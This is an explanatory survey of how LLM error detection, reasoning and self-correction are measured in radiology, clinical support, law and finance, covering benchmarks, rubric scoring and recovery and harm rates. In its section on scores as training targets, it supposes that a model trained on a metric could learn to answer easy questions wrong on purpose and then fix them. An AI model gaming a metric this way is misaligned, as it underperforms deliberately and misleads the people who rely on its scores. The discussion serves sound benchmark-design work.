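A radiology report describes what the radiologist saw and ends with an impression, the conclusion that other doctors act on. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models check reports for contradictions between the description and the impression, missing findings, confusion of left and right, wrong words and wrong units. Their main dataset contained 95,582 real reports from a Chinese hospital, and two senior radiologists found at least one such error in 4.6% of them.

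The researchers compared five models on 10,000 of the reports and chose Qwen3 for the full test. It flagged 99% of the faulty reports and passed 99% of the sound ones. About 90% of the reports it flagged were faulty, which implies roughly 490 false alarms. Its labels for contradictions were correct 75% of the time, less often than its labels for slips such as wrong units. At a second hospital, its balanced accuracy across the error categories was 94%.

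Qwen3's verdicts matched the final labels more closely (F1 of 0.94) than the two senior radiologists' first verdicts matched each other (F1 of 0.79). Each radiologist had probably missed errors that the other caught, which is a good reason to have a second reader of some kind.

Three other radiologists competed with Qwen3 on 300 reports that all contained errors. Qwen3 found and correctly classified 96% of the errors, compared with 67%, 53% and 45% for the radiologists. It took about 6 seconds per report, while they took about a minute. Because no report was error-free, this comparison can't show who raised more false alarms. Radiologists also got no credit for finding an error if they put it in the wrong category.

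The same three radiologists rated Qwen3's explanations of errors at 4.57 out of 5 on average. They agreed closely, with intraclass correlations above 0.89, and far more than the kidney specialists who marked open-ended reasoning. An explanation that "left" should be "right" leaves less room for disagreement than open-ended reasoning does. Explanations of factual slips scored 4.63, slightly higher than the 4.49 for explanations of contradictions and omissions.

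Other studies found much weaker performance. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 models on reports from three Chinese hospitals. In the three error-checking tasks, every report contained exactly one error, and the model had to identify its type. The table gives average accuracy in percent on 30 reports per task. Six physicians also checked these reports.

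| Task | Open models | Closed models | Senior physicians | Junior physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic textual errors | 42 | 43 | 75 | 58 |
| Non-standard terminology | 38 | 45 | 55 | 25 |
| Findings that contradict the impression | 58 | 62 | 92 | 85 |

The averages include some weak models, but even the best models identified only 57% of the basic errors on the full set of reports. Results also varied by hospital, with open models identifying 25% of the contradictions at one and 85% at another, so a hospital can't assume that a published score will apply to its own reports. Models miscategorized terminology problems more often than they missed them, and a wrong category would matter less to someone who only wants a warning.

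Cheng and colleagues had experts rate the models' assessments of treatment and their follow-up recommendations, but not their explanations of errors. For the recommendations, open models averaged 4.4 out of 5 and physicians averaged 1.7. The rubric gives credit for a written account of how a lesion changed, so, as with R-IDEA, some of this gap may reflect how much the physicians wrote.

In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) inserted 1,024 errors into copies of 256 reports. GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% of the errors and Llama 3.3 detected 54.0%. Both were best at detecting unsuitable recommendations, such as an urgent scan after a normal result, and worst at detecting physically impossible findings, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain. GPT-4.1 detected only 34% of the impossible findings in MRI reports. This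 study also included no error-free reports, so a model that flagged every report would have scored 100%.

Some of the variation between studies comes from how the models were prompted. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 detected 60.9% of errors when the prompt contained no examples and 84.4% when it contained a few. The study's attending and senior radiologists detected between 68.8% and 93.8%.

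### Why most warnings can be false

Someone has to read every report that a model flags. Suppose a hospital uses a model to check 10,000 reports, of which 2% are faulty. The model has a sensitivity (or recall) of 90% and a specificity of 95%, meaning it passes 95% of the sound reports.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
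| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged reports are faulty, a precision of 27%. If half of all the reports were faulty, as in a typical test set, the same model's precision would be 95%. Tests with many faulty reports therefore make a checker look far more useful than it would be in a hospital.

Finding the last 20 errors would raise sensitivity to 100% but hardly reduce the burden, because precision would rise only to 29%. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% instead would increase precision to 65%, because nearly all the false alarms come from the large number of error-free reports.

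Precision can be even lower in practice. In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's o3 on 1,000 real reports, leaving out any that physicians had already marked as wrong. With a single prompt, o3 flagged about 190 reports, but only 12 of them (6.3%) contained errors. One false alarm was a report that described no masses in the pelvis but cancer in the pelvic bones, two findings that don't contradict each other.

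The researchers then had a cheaper model remove irrelevant parts of each report and had o3 re-examine its suspected errors in a separate step. This reduced the number of flagged reports to 88, of which 14 were faulty (15.9%). At the radiologist's pay assumed in the study and one minute per report, the cost of review would fall from about $900 to $420. The lower workload is well supported, but the model's sensitivity is unknown because reviewers read only the flagged reports and could not count the errors it missed.

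### Effects on patients

None of these studies measured whether patients did better, or how often false alarms lead doctors to change a correct report. The tests of self-correction used written questions. The studies of report checking mostly counted errors without measuring their consequences, so a misspelling could count as much as naming the wrong side of the body. A model that sees only text can't find a tumour that the radiologist overlooked on the scan.

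A randomised trial of AI Consult, a related tool that checks clinicians' notes during a visit, followed patients in Kenya. The tool used GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). An earlier study of 39,849 visits, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but it found no significant difference in patient-reported outcomes.

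In the trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits judged the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans better with the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% of those in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore doesn't establish that the tool reduces treatment failure, but a useful reduction remains possible.

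The tool may have had less effect because clinicians often didn't follow its advice. Experts rated 92% of the advice in 1,000 of its most serious alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. In addition, most primary care patients have mild conditions, many of which clear up without treatment, so better decisions may change few outcomes. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* suggests that detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths could require more than 100,000 patients.

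## Assessing reasoning in law and finance

Many legal and financial answers can't be confirmed by a later test, as a medical diagnosis often can, and two competent professionals can give different answers that are both defensible. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) had three legal experts mark the same 50 exam answers from 0 to 10, and their marks differed by almost two points on average. Test designers can reduce this disagreement by choosing questions with one clear answer. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this, which meant leaving out strategy, negotiation and judgement under uncertainty.

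A legal answer also has to rest on the right authority, meaning a statute or court decision that exists, applies to the case and is still valid. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) describes a test in which models had to identify the rule that a French court had applied without citing it. In 28 of their 66 false alarms, the models picked the right area of law but the wrong rule. The human annotators had disagreed on 45 of those 66 cases, so the reference labels were often uncertain.

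The cost of a mistake also varies widely. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, cite JPMorgan Chase's $6 billion trading loss of 2012, to which a spreadsheet error contributed. A misspelt name in the same files would have cost nothing. A score that counts errors equally can't reflect this difference, so researchers often weight criteria differently.

### How experts write and weight a rubric

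The largest public set of such rubrics is in *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025). The 182 professionals recruited for it wrote 500 legal and 600 financial tasks based on their own work and their clients' questions. Each task has a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria. Each criterion must test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer and contain all the information a grader needs.

The expert who writes the rubric gives each criterion a weight from −10 to +10. Weights of 8 to 10 are for points an answer fails without, 4 to 7 for points that make it materially better, and 1 to 3 for optional extras. Negative weights use the same scale for things a good answer should not contain. A second expert edits the rubric. Independent experts later reviewed the criteria and agreed with 93.9% of them.

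An LLM judge, o4-mini, then decides which criteria an answer meets.

score = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of the positive weights

On 101 tasks, the judge's verdicts agreed with those of two experts at an average kappa of 0.60, and the experts agreed with each other at 0.59. The judge can therefore replace an expert about as well as another expert could, although neither level of agreement is high.

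### A right conclusion on the wrong authority

One published task is about a client in New Hampshire who used his phone to film a police officer searching his house without a warrant. The officer arrested him in the driveway, and he now faces a felony wiretapping charge because the video has sound. His lawyer asks how best to fight the charge before trial.

The table grades two invented answers on six of the full rubric's more than 20 criteria. Akyürek and colleagues class a mention of *State v. Gerring* as "detrimental", which allows a weight from −4 to −7, and the example assumes −6.

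| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites *Glik v. Cunniffe*, the prevailing federal appeals decision for the region | +10 | No | Yes |
| States that people may record police officers at work in public | +10 | Yes | Yes |
| Infers that a driveway is often publicly visible | +7 | Yes | Yes |
| Argues for dismissal if the indictment doesn't allege a knowing offence | +9 | Yes | No |
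| Says the charge will probably be dismissed | +8 | Yes | No |
| Mentions *State v. Gerring* | −6 | Yes | No |
| Points out of 44 | | 28 (64%) | 27 (61%) |

Answer 1 reaches the correct conclusion but bases the right to record on the wrong case. A lawyer who copied it into a motion would give the court an argument without its proper legal basis. Answer 2 is incomplete, but the lawyer can use everything in it and add the missing argument. Answer 1 still scores higher, because its two extra points outweigh the wrong citation.

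The gap grows if Answer 1 relies on a wrong case that the rubric's author didn't think of, because there is then no penalty and its score rises to 34/44, or 77%. To compare categories of criteria, Akyürek and colleagues use a second formula that measures each score from the lowest possible one, which avoids some problems with negative weights. It wouldn't help here, because Answer 1 would still be ahead and a blank page would earn 12% for not mentioning *Gerring*.

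### Partial credit and fully correct answers

Drozdov and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which an answer counts only if it meets every criterion and all its citations are valid. Both New Hampshire answers would fail. Their benchmark has 413 questions on US law, written and reviewed by 15 practising attorneys, who spent about four hours on each question. The models could search the web and a database of court decisions.

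| Model | Share of rubric points (%) | Fully correct (%) | Fully correct without search tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4 | 42.9 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4 | 40.0 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.6 | 38.5 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.9 | 23.2 | 4.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 68.8 | 15.3 | 4.1 |

These models came out between February and June 2026, and newer ones would probably do better. Sonnet 4.6 earned slightly more rubric points than Opus 4.8 but gave fewer fully correct answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was less than five points behind both on the rubric but gave far fewer fully correct answers than either.

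Across all 13 models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one of the most heavily weighted criteria. Another 4.3% met every criterion but failed because a cited link was invalid or didn't lead to the claimed authority. The link check doesn't test whether a real case supports the argument, so assessing that still depends on the rubric.

The share of fully correct answers also fell as the number of criteria rose, from 41.8% for questions with six or fewer to 15.2% for those with 13 or more. If a model had an independent 85% chance of meeting each of nine criteria, it would meet all nine only 23% of the time. Opus 4.8 met every criterion much more often than that, so its omissions must be concentrated in some questions.

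Requiring an answer to meet every criterion can also magnify the effect of a judge's mistakes. In a test on 341 criteria, the judge, GPT-5.4, wrongly failed about one in ten that most attorneys had passed. If these mistakes were random, a perfect answer with nine criteria would pass less than 40% of the time. But when Drozdov and colleagues compared verdicts on 45 whole answers, the judge agreed with the attorneys on 39, about as often as the attorneys agreed with each other. Its mistakes therefore seem to cluster in a few answers.

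### Exam marks

LEXam tests models on 340 law exams from the University of Zurich, in English and German. It has 2,841 open questions with model answers by professors, and 4,696 multiple-choice questions. Three LLM judges mark each open answer, and the lowest mark counts. To check this combined judge, three experts also marked 50 answers. Each expert's marks were compared with the average of the other two, and the combined judge was closer to that average than the expert was on 34 to 37 of the answers. This supports using the combined judge, although a judge that avoids extreme marks has an advantage in such a comparison.

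GPT-5 had the best published score on the open questions, 70.2 out of 100. This score isn't equivalent to an exam mark of 70%, because Fan and colleagues had no student results to compare it with, and taking the lowest of three marks makes it stricter than an ordinary grade.

GPT-5.2 had the best score on multiple-choice questions with 16 options, at 52.5%. Scores depend heavily on the number of options. On one set of questions about five legal statements each, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.6% with four options and 35.6% with 32. The 32 options cover every combination of true and false, so the model has to judge all five statements correctly. If its errors are independent, it judges about 81% of single statements correctly. The same legal knowledge could therefore produce a score of 36%, 69% or 81%, depending on the question format.

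### What a high rubric score does not show

An exam board chooses a pass mark for candidates who will usually go on to supervised work. Both New Hampshire answers would pass at 60%. A professional reviewer instead asks whether a client can act on the answer, and may reject it for a single fault. The reviewer can also object to something that is not in any rubric.

A model's marks can also differ sharply between criteria, which a single total would partly hide. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which rules on public procurement disputes. Every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions in the written test, while the examining committee praised the models' style and language.

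A higher rubric score may not mean that a model knows more law. In early December 2026, Scale AI, the company behind PRBench, listed Muse Spark 1.3 first on the legal tasks with 61.2%. GPT-5, from 2025, had 49.0%, while the much newer GPT-6.2 Astra had 43.1%. Claude Fable 5.2 was almost ten points behind Claude Fable 5.1. The newer models probably don't know less law. They may write shorter answers or leave out points that the rubric's author wanted, and o4-mini, the grader, may miss points that they express in an unfamiliar way. The same caution applies to finance, where Scale AI also listed Muse Spark 1.3 first (59.5%).

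Rubric points also don't measure the work of checking an answer. In the study by Drozdov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320 words per answer, while the attorneys' answers averaged 536. The extra text was mostly background and structure, but a lawyer responsible for the advice still has to read it.

### Finding errors in judgments and financial documents

Some studies test whether models can find errors in other people's work. *AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 8,700 Chinese criminal judgments, some with the charge, prison term or fine changed. The model had to say whether a judgment contained an error, name its type and correct it. Qwen3-Max was right 92.0% of the time on detecting errors, 94.8% on naming their type and 74.1% on correcting them. GPT-5.1 scored 86.4%, 89.4% and 50.9%. Li and colleagues scored corrections against the original judgment, although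 the law may allow more than one sentence.

They conclude that people did substantially better on a sample of 150 judgments. The difference is clear for corrections, where people had an F1 of 70.1 and Qwen3-Max 53.8, but for detection the figures were 49.5 and 48.5. Each detection figure is the average of the F1 for faulty judgments and the F1 for sound ones. If all the sampled judgments were faulty, the second F1 would be zero and the average could not exceed 50. Both people and the model would then have been nearly perfect at detection, although scores near 50 could otherwise be mistaken for guessing.

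He et al. inserted 4,123 errors into 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese. A model had to quote the faulty sentence and name the type of error. GPT-4o did best of the models, with an overall F1 of 48.3, compared with 63.6 for people. The table gives recall and precision in percent.

| Type of error | Recall, GPT-4o | Recall, people | Precision, GPT-4o | Precision, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
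| General, such as an impossible date | 78.8 | 60.6 | 39.2 | 83.3 |
| Financial knowledge, such as a misused term | 52.4 | 44.7 | 43.2 | 85.0 |
| Financial reasoning, such as text that contradicts a table | 57.4 | 44.0 | 28.4 | 84.6 |

GPT-4o found more errors of every type than people did, and performed worse overall only because it raised so many false alarms. It had an unusual advantage because He and colleagues had used it to write the errors. The study tested no recent frontier models, so it provides little evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

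Programs can check some financial answers too. *FormaFin* (2026) describes a small model that turns the terms of a loan agreement into formulas that check other models' answers. The formulas caught 95.6% of a frontier model's errors and at least 98% of open models' errors. Only 24.1% of the weakest model's answers were right, but 99.0% of its answers that passed the check were right. The check is external feedback, and it doesn't cover misleading explanations by a company's management, which *AuditFraudBench* (2026) says earlier audit tests also left out.

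### Revising a financial answer

There is little evidence on how often models improve or damage their own legal advice when they revise it. *AR-BENCH* tests only corrections of other people's judgments. Finance has at least one detailed study, *When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which tested three open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on three sets of questions about company reports. The study divided each correct answer into its required facts and counted how many the models added or spoiled in a second pass.

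When asked in general terms to check their answers against the report and revise them, the models recovered 8.1% of the missing facts and damaged 6.7% of the correct ones. By the break-even rule, such a request helps only if the first answer lacks more than 6.7 / (8.1 + 6.7) = 45% of the required facts. On FinQA, a set of numerical questions, all three models became slightly less accurate. Each had a net loss of four to six correct answers out of 1,147, which could be due to chance, but none showed a benefit.

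Many errors remained because the models checked the wrong thing. Suppose a report gives revenue of $50 million for 2023 and $60 million for 2024, and an answer swaps the two. A model that only checks whether both numbers appear in the report will confirm the answer.

Guo and colleagues therefore had the model diagnose the answer first, and allowed a revision only if it would probably help. The revision request named a specific relation to check, such as which year a value belongs to, and pointed to the relevant passage. The model could add a missing fact or replace a faulty one, but couldn't rewrite the rest. This method recovered 14.6% of the missing facts and damaged 2.1% of the correct ones. Accuracy on FinQA rose by about three points for each model. The method used 56% more tokens than the general request.

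Limiting the edits seems to have mattered most. When Guo and colleagues let one model rewrite freely, its score on a set of 135 questions fell from 35.6% to 27.4%, a difference of 11 answers. The method also needs many questions with known answers to estimate when a revision will help. Guo and colleagues used between 910 and 6,251 for each set, and a bank or law firm may not have that many for its own work.

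## Why no single score has become standard

The studies of medicine, law and finance used scores that nobody can convert into one another, such as R-IDEA points, weighted criteria and the share of missing facts that a revision recovers. A standard metric would let someone compare two models' reasoning or self-correction by looking up one number for each. It would have to meet at least five conditions.

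- *An agreed object.* Researchers agree on what the number measures, for example finding errors or repairing them.
- *A reference for correctness.* Someone or something can decide whether a step or a revision is right.
- *Comparability.* Different models face the same test.
- *Stability.* Small changes of procedure, such as a reworded prompt, barely affect the result.
- *Agreed weights.* People agree on how much each kind of error counts.

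Outcome accuracy on a fixed set of questions comes fairly close to meeting all five conditions, which helps explain why developers report it. An answer key supplies the reference, every model gets the same questions, and each question is worth one point. It falls short mainly on stability. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) cites a finding that prompt format alone can change performance by up to 40% in business settings. Scores for reasoning and self-correction have difficulty meeting each of the five conditions.

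### Different abilities under one name

Detecting an error, locating it and fixing it are separate abilities. In Li's study of school mathematics, GPT-3.5 noticed far more of its errors than Claude 3 Haiku did, yet they corrected similar shares. Li also gave each model its own guess about where the error was. With this hint, GPT-3.5 corrected 15.5% of its errors instead of 26.8%, and Claude 3 Haiku 12.8% instead of 29.1%. (Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek went from five corrections to eight, out of 30 errors.)

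Researchers also disagree about what reasoning is. Nwadike and colleagues define it as a search. *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* (2026) treats it as a debate, in which a model must handle a claim, a counter-claim and a synthesis of the two. GPT-5-chat lost more than 40 of 100 points on school mathematics under this method. The loss may reflect a weakness in the model, or it may only mean that the method suits arithmetic poorly, since arithmetic offers little to debate.

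The best reply is that exams combine abilities too. A mathematics grade adds up algebra and geometry, and loses little because pupils who are good at one tend to be good at the other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how to test whether this holds for models. In the simplest version, each test score has three parts:

score = weight × hidden ability + part specific to the test + random error

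A single number would be a fair summary if scores for detection, location and repair rose and fell together across many models, because one underlying ability could then account for most of the differences between models. Li's three models are far too few to test this. The results so far give little reason to expect such a pattern, but they don't rule it out.

### Tasks without an agreed correct step

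A calculator can settle whether 12 × 15 is 170, but specialists often can't settle whether a diagnosis follows from the evidence. When the four kidney specialists marked models' reasoning, their average mark had a reliability of only 0.36. A metric that uses such marks as its reference can't be more precise than they are.

One option is to limit the standard to tasks with checkable steps, such as mathematics and programming. That would work, but good results in mathematics don't fully carry over to other subjects, so the score would be weak evidence of how well a model reasons about medicine or law. Another option is to score models against the spread of expert opinion, as the script concordance test does. This provides a reference when there is no single right answer, but it measures agreement with a panel rather than correctness.

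### Each model is tested on its own errors

A recovery rate covers only the questions that a model got wrong, so the set of questions varies by model, whereas outcome accuracy uses the same questions for every model. Li's three models, for example, each revised a different set of errors.

Suppose two models are equally good at correcting their own errors. Each can fix 50% of its calculation slips and 10% of its misreadings of the problem.

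| | Calculation slips | Misreadings | Errors fixed | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 40 | 10 | 20 + 1 = 21 of 50 | 42% |
| Stronger model | 4 | 10 | 2 + 1 = 3 of 14 | 21% |

The weaker model's recovery rate is twice as high only because it makes more of the errors that are easy to fix.

Planted errors, such as those in Tsui's benchmark, avoid this problem because every model can be given the same ones. But a model may fix them more easily than its own, so the test measures a slightly different ability.

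A second solution comes from population statistics. To compare death rates in a young country and an old one, statisticians calculate a rate for each age group and apply both sets of rates to the same mix of ages. Similarly, applying each model's rates for slips and misreadings to a pool with equal numbers of each would give both models above a score of 30%.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, tested a related idea on generated arithmetic problems with five levels of nesting. The task was to predict a model's accuracy after it had seen another model's solution, using rates measured on other problems. When the new problems all came from one level, predictions were off by an average of 7.1 points using pooled rates and 3.8 points using separate rates for each level. GSM8K problems aren't labelled with such levels, however, and the six features Reitich tried, such as question length,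 hardly separated problems with high rates from those with low ones. Standardising the pool therefore requires a good classification of errors, which researchers don't yet have for most tasks.

### Initial accuracy and procedure

A gain in accuracy depends on how often the model was right initially. Reporting R and H separately helps, but both rates also vary with the procedure. Reitich had Llama 3.2 and Mistral each solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after reading the other's solution. Llama fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers and changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones. Mistral fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers and got 10 of its 173 right answers wrong the second time.

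In another experiment, Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs, all of which had passed their tests. It broke 28 of them, but 100 when the request also included material written by Mistral. Reitich concludes that the two rates are "not fixed properties of a model". These experiments supplied outside text, so they don't test intrinsic self-correction, but Yang and colleagues found large shifts from changing only the prompt's wording. Answers that the scoring program can't read also distort initial accuracy, R and H.

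Blood pressure readings also depend on procedure, so doctors take them the same way each time. Researchers could likewise fix the prompts, the token limit and the answer format. A single prompt may suit some models better than others, so it would be safer to use several and publish the range of scores. This obstacle looks solvable with enough coordination.

### Traces that may not be the reasoning

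A trace can be a poor record of how the model reached its answer. Barez and others, cited by Şenol and colleagues, examined whether a trace is sound, whether it influenced the answer and whether it is complete. They found that current methods often fail on all three counts. Scoring the trace may then mean grading text that had little to do with the answer.

A written argument can be useful even if it doesn't reflect the model's internal activity. A proof is valid whatever produced it, and a doctor who reads a model's case for a diagnosis has to judge the case itself. This is a convincing reason to score the trace when people use it as an argument, but not when they use the score to predict how the model will behave on the next problem. Scores that only compare answers before and after a revision avoid this difficulty, but they ignore the reasoning.

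### Scores as training targets

A score can stop measuring ability once developers train models to raise it. A model rewarded for a high recovery rate could learn to get easy questions wrong at first and fix them on the second pass, and one rewarded for a low harm rate could learn never to change an answer.

The same can happen without direct training. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, point out that when many groups try to improve on a popular benchmark, the techniques that survive are those that suit it.

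Outcome accuracy has the same weakness but has remained useful because people keep writing new questions. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret and using programs to generate new ones. This works well when the program can also produce the correct answer. New labels for reasoning steps take much more work. Hard2Verify, for example, required hundreds of hours of expert work.

### How much should a harmful change count?

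Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly before a second pass. Model A has a recovery rate of 40% and a harm rate of 4%, so it fixes 80 of its 200 wrong answers and makes 32 of its 800 correct answers wrong, a gain of 4.8 percentage points. Model B has a recovery rate of 10% and a harm rate of 0.5%, so it fixes 20 answers and makes 4 wrong, a gain of 1.6 points.

That comparison treats a recovery and a harmful change as equally important. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* gives a more general formula, in which a weight w expresses how many recoveries it takes to make up for one harmful change:

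net value = (1 − initial accuracy) × R − w × initial accuracy × H

For model A this is 8 − 3.2w points, and for model B it is 2 − 0.4w.

| Weight of a harmful change | Model A | Model B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.8 | +1.6 | A |
| 2 | +1.6 | +1.2 | A |
| 3 | −1.6 | +0.8 | B |
| 6 | −11.2 | −0.4 | No second pass |

The ranking changes at a weight of about 2.1. Model A's second pass does more harm than good above a weight of 2.5, and model B's does above 5. The full formula also subtracts a penalty for the extra computation, but the paper's experiments use only a weight of 1 and no computation penalty.

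Nobody can set this weight for every use. In a trivia game it is probably close to 1. In a hospital, leaving an implausible dose uncorrected might do little damage because a pharmacist may question it anyway, while changing a correct dose to a plausible wrong one could do a lot. Errors of the same type can also do very different amounts of harm, as the financial examples showed.

Choosing the model with the lowest harm rate isn't a safe default. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) examines clinical prediction models that receive corrections to two pieces of information per case. Selecting the model with less harm led to fewer rescued predictions (wrong before the corrections and right afterwards) and worse predictions overall. These models don't revise their own answers, but harm rate can mislead in the same way for language models, since one that rarely changes its answers does little harm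 but also fixes few errors.

People don't have to agree on a weight if researchers publish the weight at which the ranking changes. For example, any reader can use the statement "A is better if a harmful change counts less than 2.1 times as much as a recovery." But this threshold holds only at 80% initial accuracy. If both models kept their rates of recovery and harmful change but started at 95%, A would lose 1.8 points even with equal weights, while B would barely change.

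### Scores that researchers have proposed

Several published formulas turn the same three quantities (initial accuracy, R and H) into one number. Applied to models A and B, they disagree.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | +4.8 points | +1.6 points | A |
| Relative self-correction score | 0.65 | 0.55 | A |
| R / H | 10 | 20 | B |
| Accuracy after many rounds, R / (R + H) | 90.9% | 95.2% | B |

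The first two scores depend on accuracy after one revision. The last two compare the rates with each other without accounting for the model's initial accuracy, so a low harm rate has more influence. None of the four is wrong, but they measure different things.

A developer can tell that a second pass helps if R/H exceeds the ratio of right to wrong first answers, which is 4 at 80% accuracy. Both models pass this test. R/H works less well for ranking models. A model with a recovery rate of 1% and a harm rate of 0.05% has the same R/H as model B, but its second pass would add only 0.16 points. If the harm rate is zero, R/H is undefined.

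There seems to be no count of how many studies use each score, so the comparisons of use below are rough. In mathematics, the closest thing to a standard is the first-error F1 from *ProcessBench*, which many groups have reported since 2024. Every verifier reads the same solutions, experts supply the labels, and the formula fixes the weights. But the score measures how well a model checks other models' work and doesn't cover revision.

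Researchers who use the same data may still choose different scores. *LUCID* (November 2026) describes a way to correct a model's ratings of individual steps and tests it on PRM800K and *ProcessBench*. On PRM800K, the share of steps that GPT-5-mini rated correctly rose 6.7 points, from 79.0% to 85.7%. But 91.6% of the steps in the evaluation were sound, so accepting every step would have scored higher. On a subset with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, accuracy rose only 1.2 points, from 57.1% to 58.3%. The measured improvement therefore depends on the mix of sound and unsound steps.

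Convergence and overshoot rates come from control theory, the study of systems that adjust themselves by feedback, such as thermostats. They are much less common. Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, introduced a set of them for a system that revises its answers for up to three rounds. After each round, the system estimates how serious the errors in its answer are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate combines the agreement among five solutions, the model's stated confidence and a check of the links between steps. The researchers then calculate three rates over all tasks:

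- *Convergence rate:* the share of tasks in which the last two estimates differ by less than 0.05.
- *Overshoot rate:* the share in which the estimate rises by more than 0.1 in some round.
- *Oscillation rate:* the share in which the answer changes and then changes back.

The first two rates don't use the answer key. A wrong answer counts as converged if the estimate is steady, and an answer that got worse doesn't count as overshoot if the estimate doesn't rise. The system also uses these estimates to decide when to stop and when to go back to an earlier version, which gives it an advantage on its own measures.

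On 440 tasks, Wu and colleagues report an overshoot rate of 8.2%, compared with 13.9% for the best earlier method, a reduction of 41%. Their other figures suggest a reduction of only 21%. If both methods started from the reported accuracy of 58.4%, theirs changed about 7.2 right answers per 100 tasks to wrong ones, and the earlier method changed about 9.1.

When a model's revisions converge, that alone is not evidence of quality. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), GPT-5.5 repeatedly refined the abstracts of machine learning papers. The edits shrank quickly until the text hardly changed, which the paper describes as settling into wording that the model prefers. A developer could use this pattern to decide when to stop revising, but not to judge whether the text has improved.

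Tracking the answers between the first and the last is still useful. *BiVerify* (2026) reports that 288 initially wrong answers became right at some point during a correction process, but 27 of them were wrong again by the end. Comparing only the first and final answers would show 261 recoveries and miss the 27 that were later reversed.

A multi-dimensional profile scores each ability separately. Şenol and colleagues propose one called RQEval, with scores for correctness, consistency, robustness to rewording, coherence between neighbouring sentences, efficiency and stability of the trace. Users can combine the six scores with one of seven sets of weights, including one for medical triage and one for legal work. Self-correction isn't among the six, though the researchers mention it as a possible addition. HELM, an older evaluation of language models, also reports several qualities side by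 side. RQEval has so far covered seven models and 975 questions in the researchers' own study.

In an earlier version of the analysis, the ranking of the models changed substantially with the weights. Most of those changes disappeared when the researchers fixed the scoring program, which had, for instance, accepted the "d" in "drastic" as the answer D. Six of the seven sets of weights now give the same ranking. The seventh, which puts half the weight on efficiency, swaps two pairs of models whose combined scores differ by 0.005 and 0.001.

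The ranking is stable partly because several of the scores overlap. Correctness had a correlation of 0.93 with consistency and 0.92 with efficiency, whose formula includes correctness. Only coherence was unrelated to all the others, with a correlation of −0.08 with correctness. Şenol and colleagues take this as a sign that coherence adds information, which it might, but a random number would also be unrelated to correctness. The small model Phi-2 had the highest coherence and the lowest correctness, and any single-sentence answer automatically gets full marks for coherence. Before relying on this score, an assessor would need to know that it agrees with expert judgements of the same traces.

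### Missing conventions and deeper obstacles

Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Reasoning was the most common subject, at 18.5% of the benchmarks.

Some of the weaknesses they found come from poor habits that better reporting could fix. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53.4% offered evidence that they measured what they claimed to. Other findings suggest disagreement about the subject itself. Of the benchmarks that defined what they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition. And 61.2% described an ability made up of several others. Bean and colleagues generally recommend measuring each part of such an ability separately. These percentages are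 only a rough guide to tests of reasoning, because they cover all kinds of benchmark and the reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper.

Self-correction research has both kinds of problem. The naming problem is a matter of convention, since at least five groups have used the same two rates under different names.

| Study | Name for R | Name for H |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Critique score | 1 − confidence level |
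| Liu and Meng | Error correction rate | Error introduction rate |
| Reitich | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
| *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
| *The Calibration Floor* | Repair rate | Damage rate |

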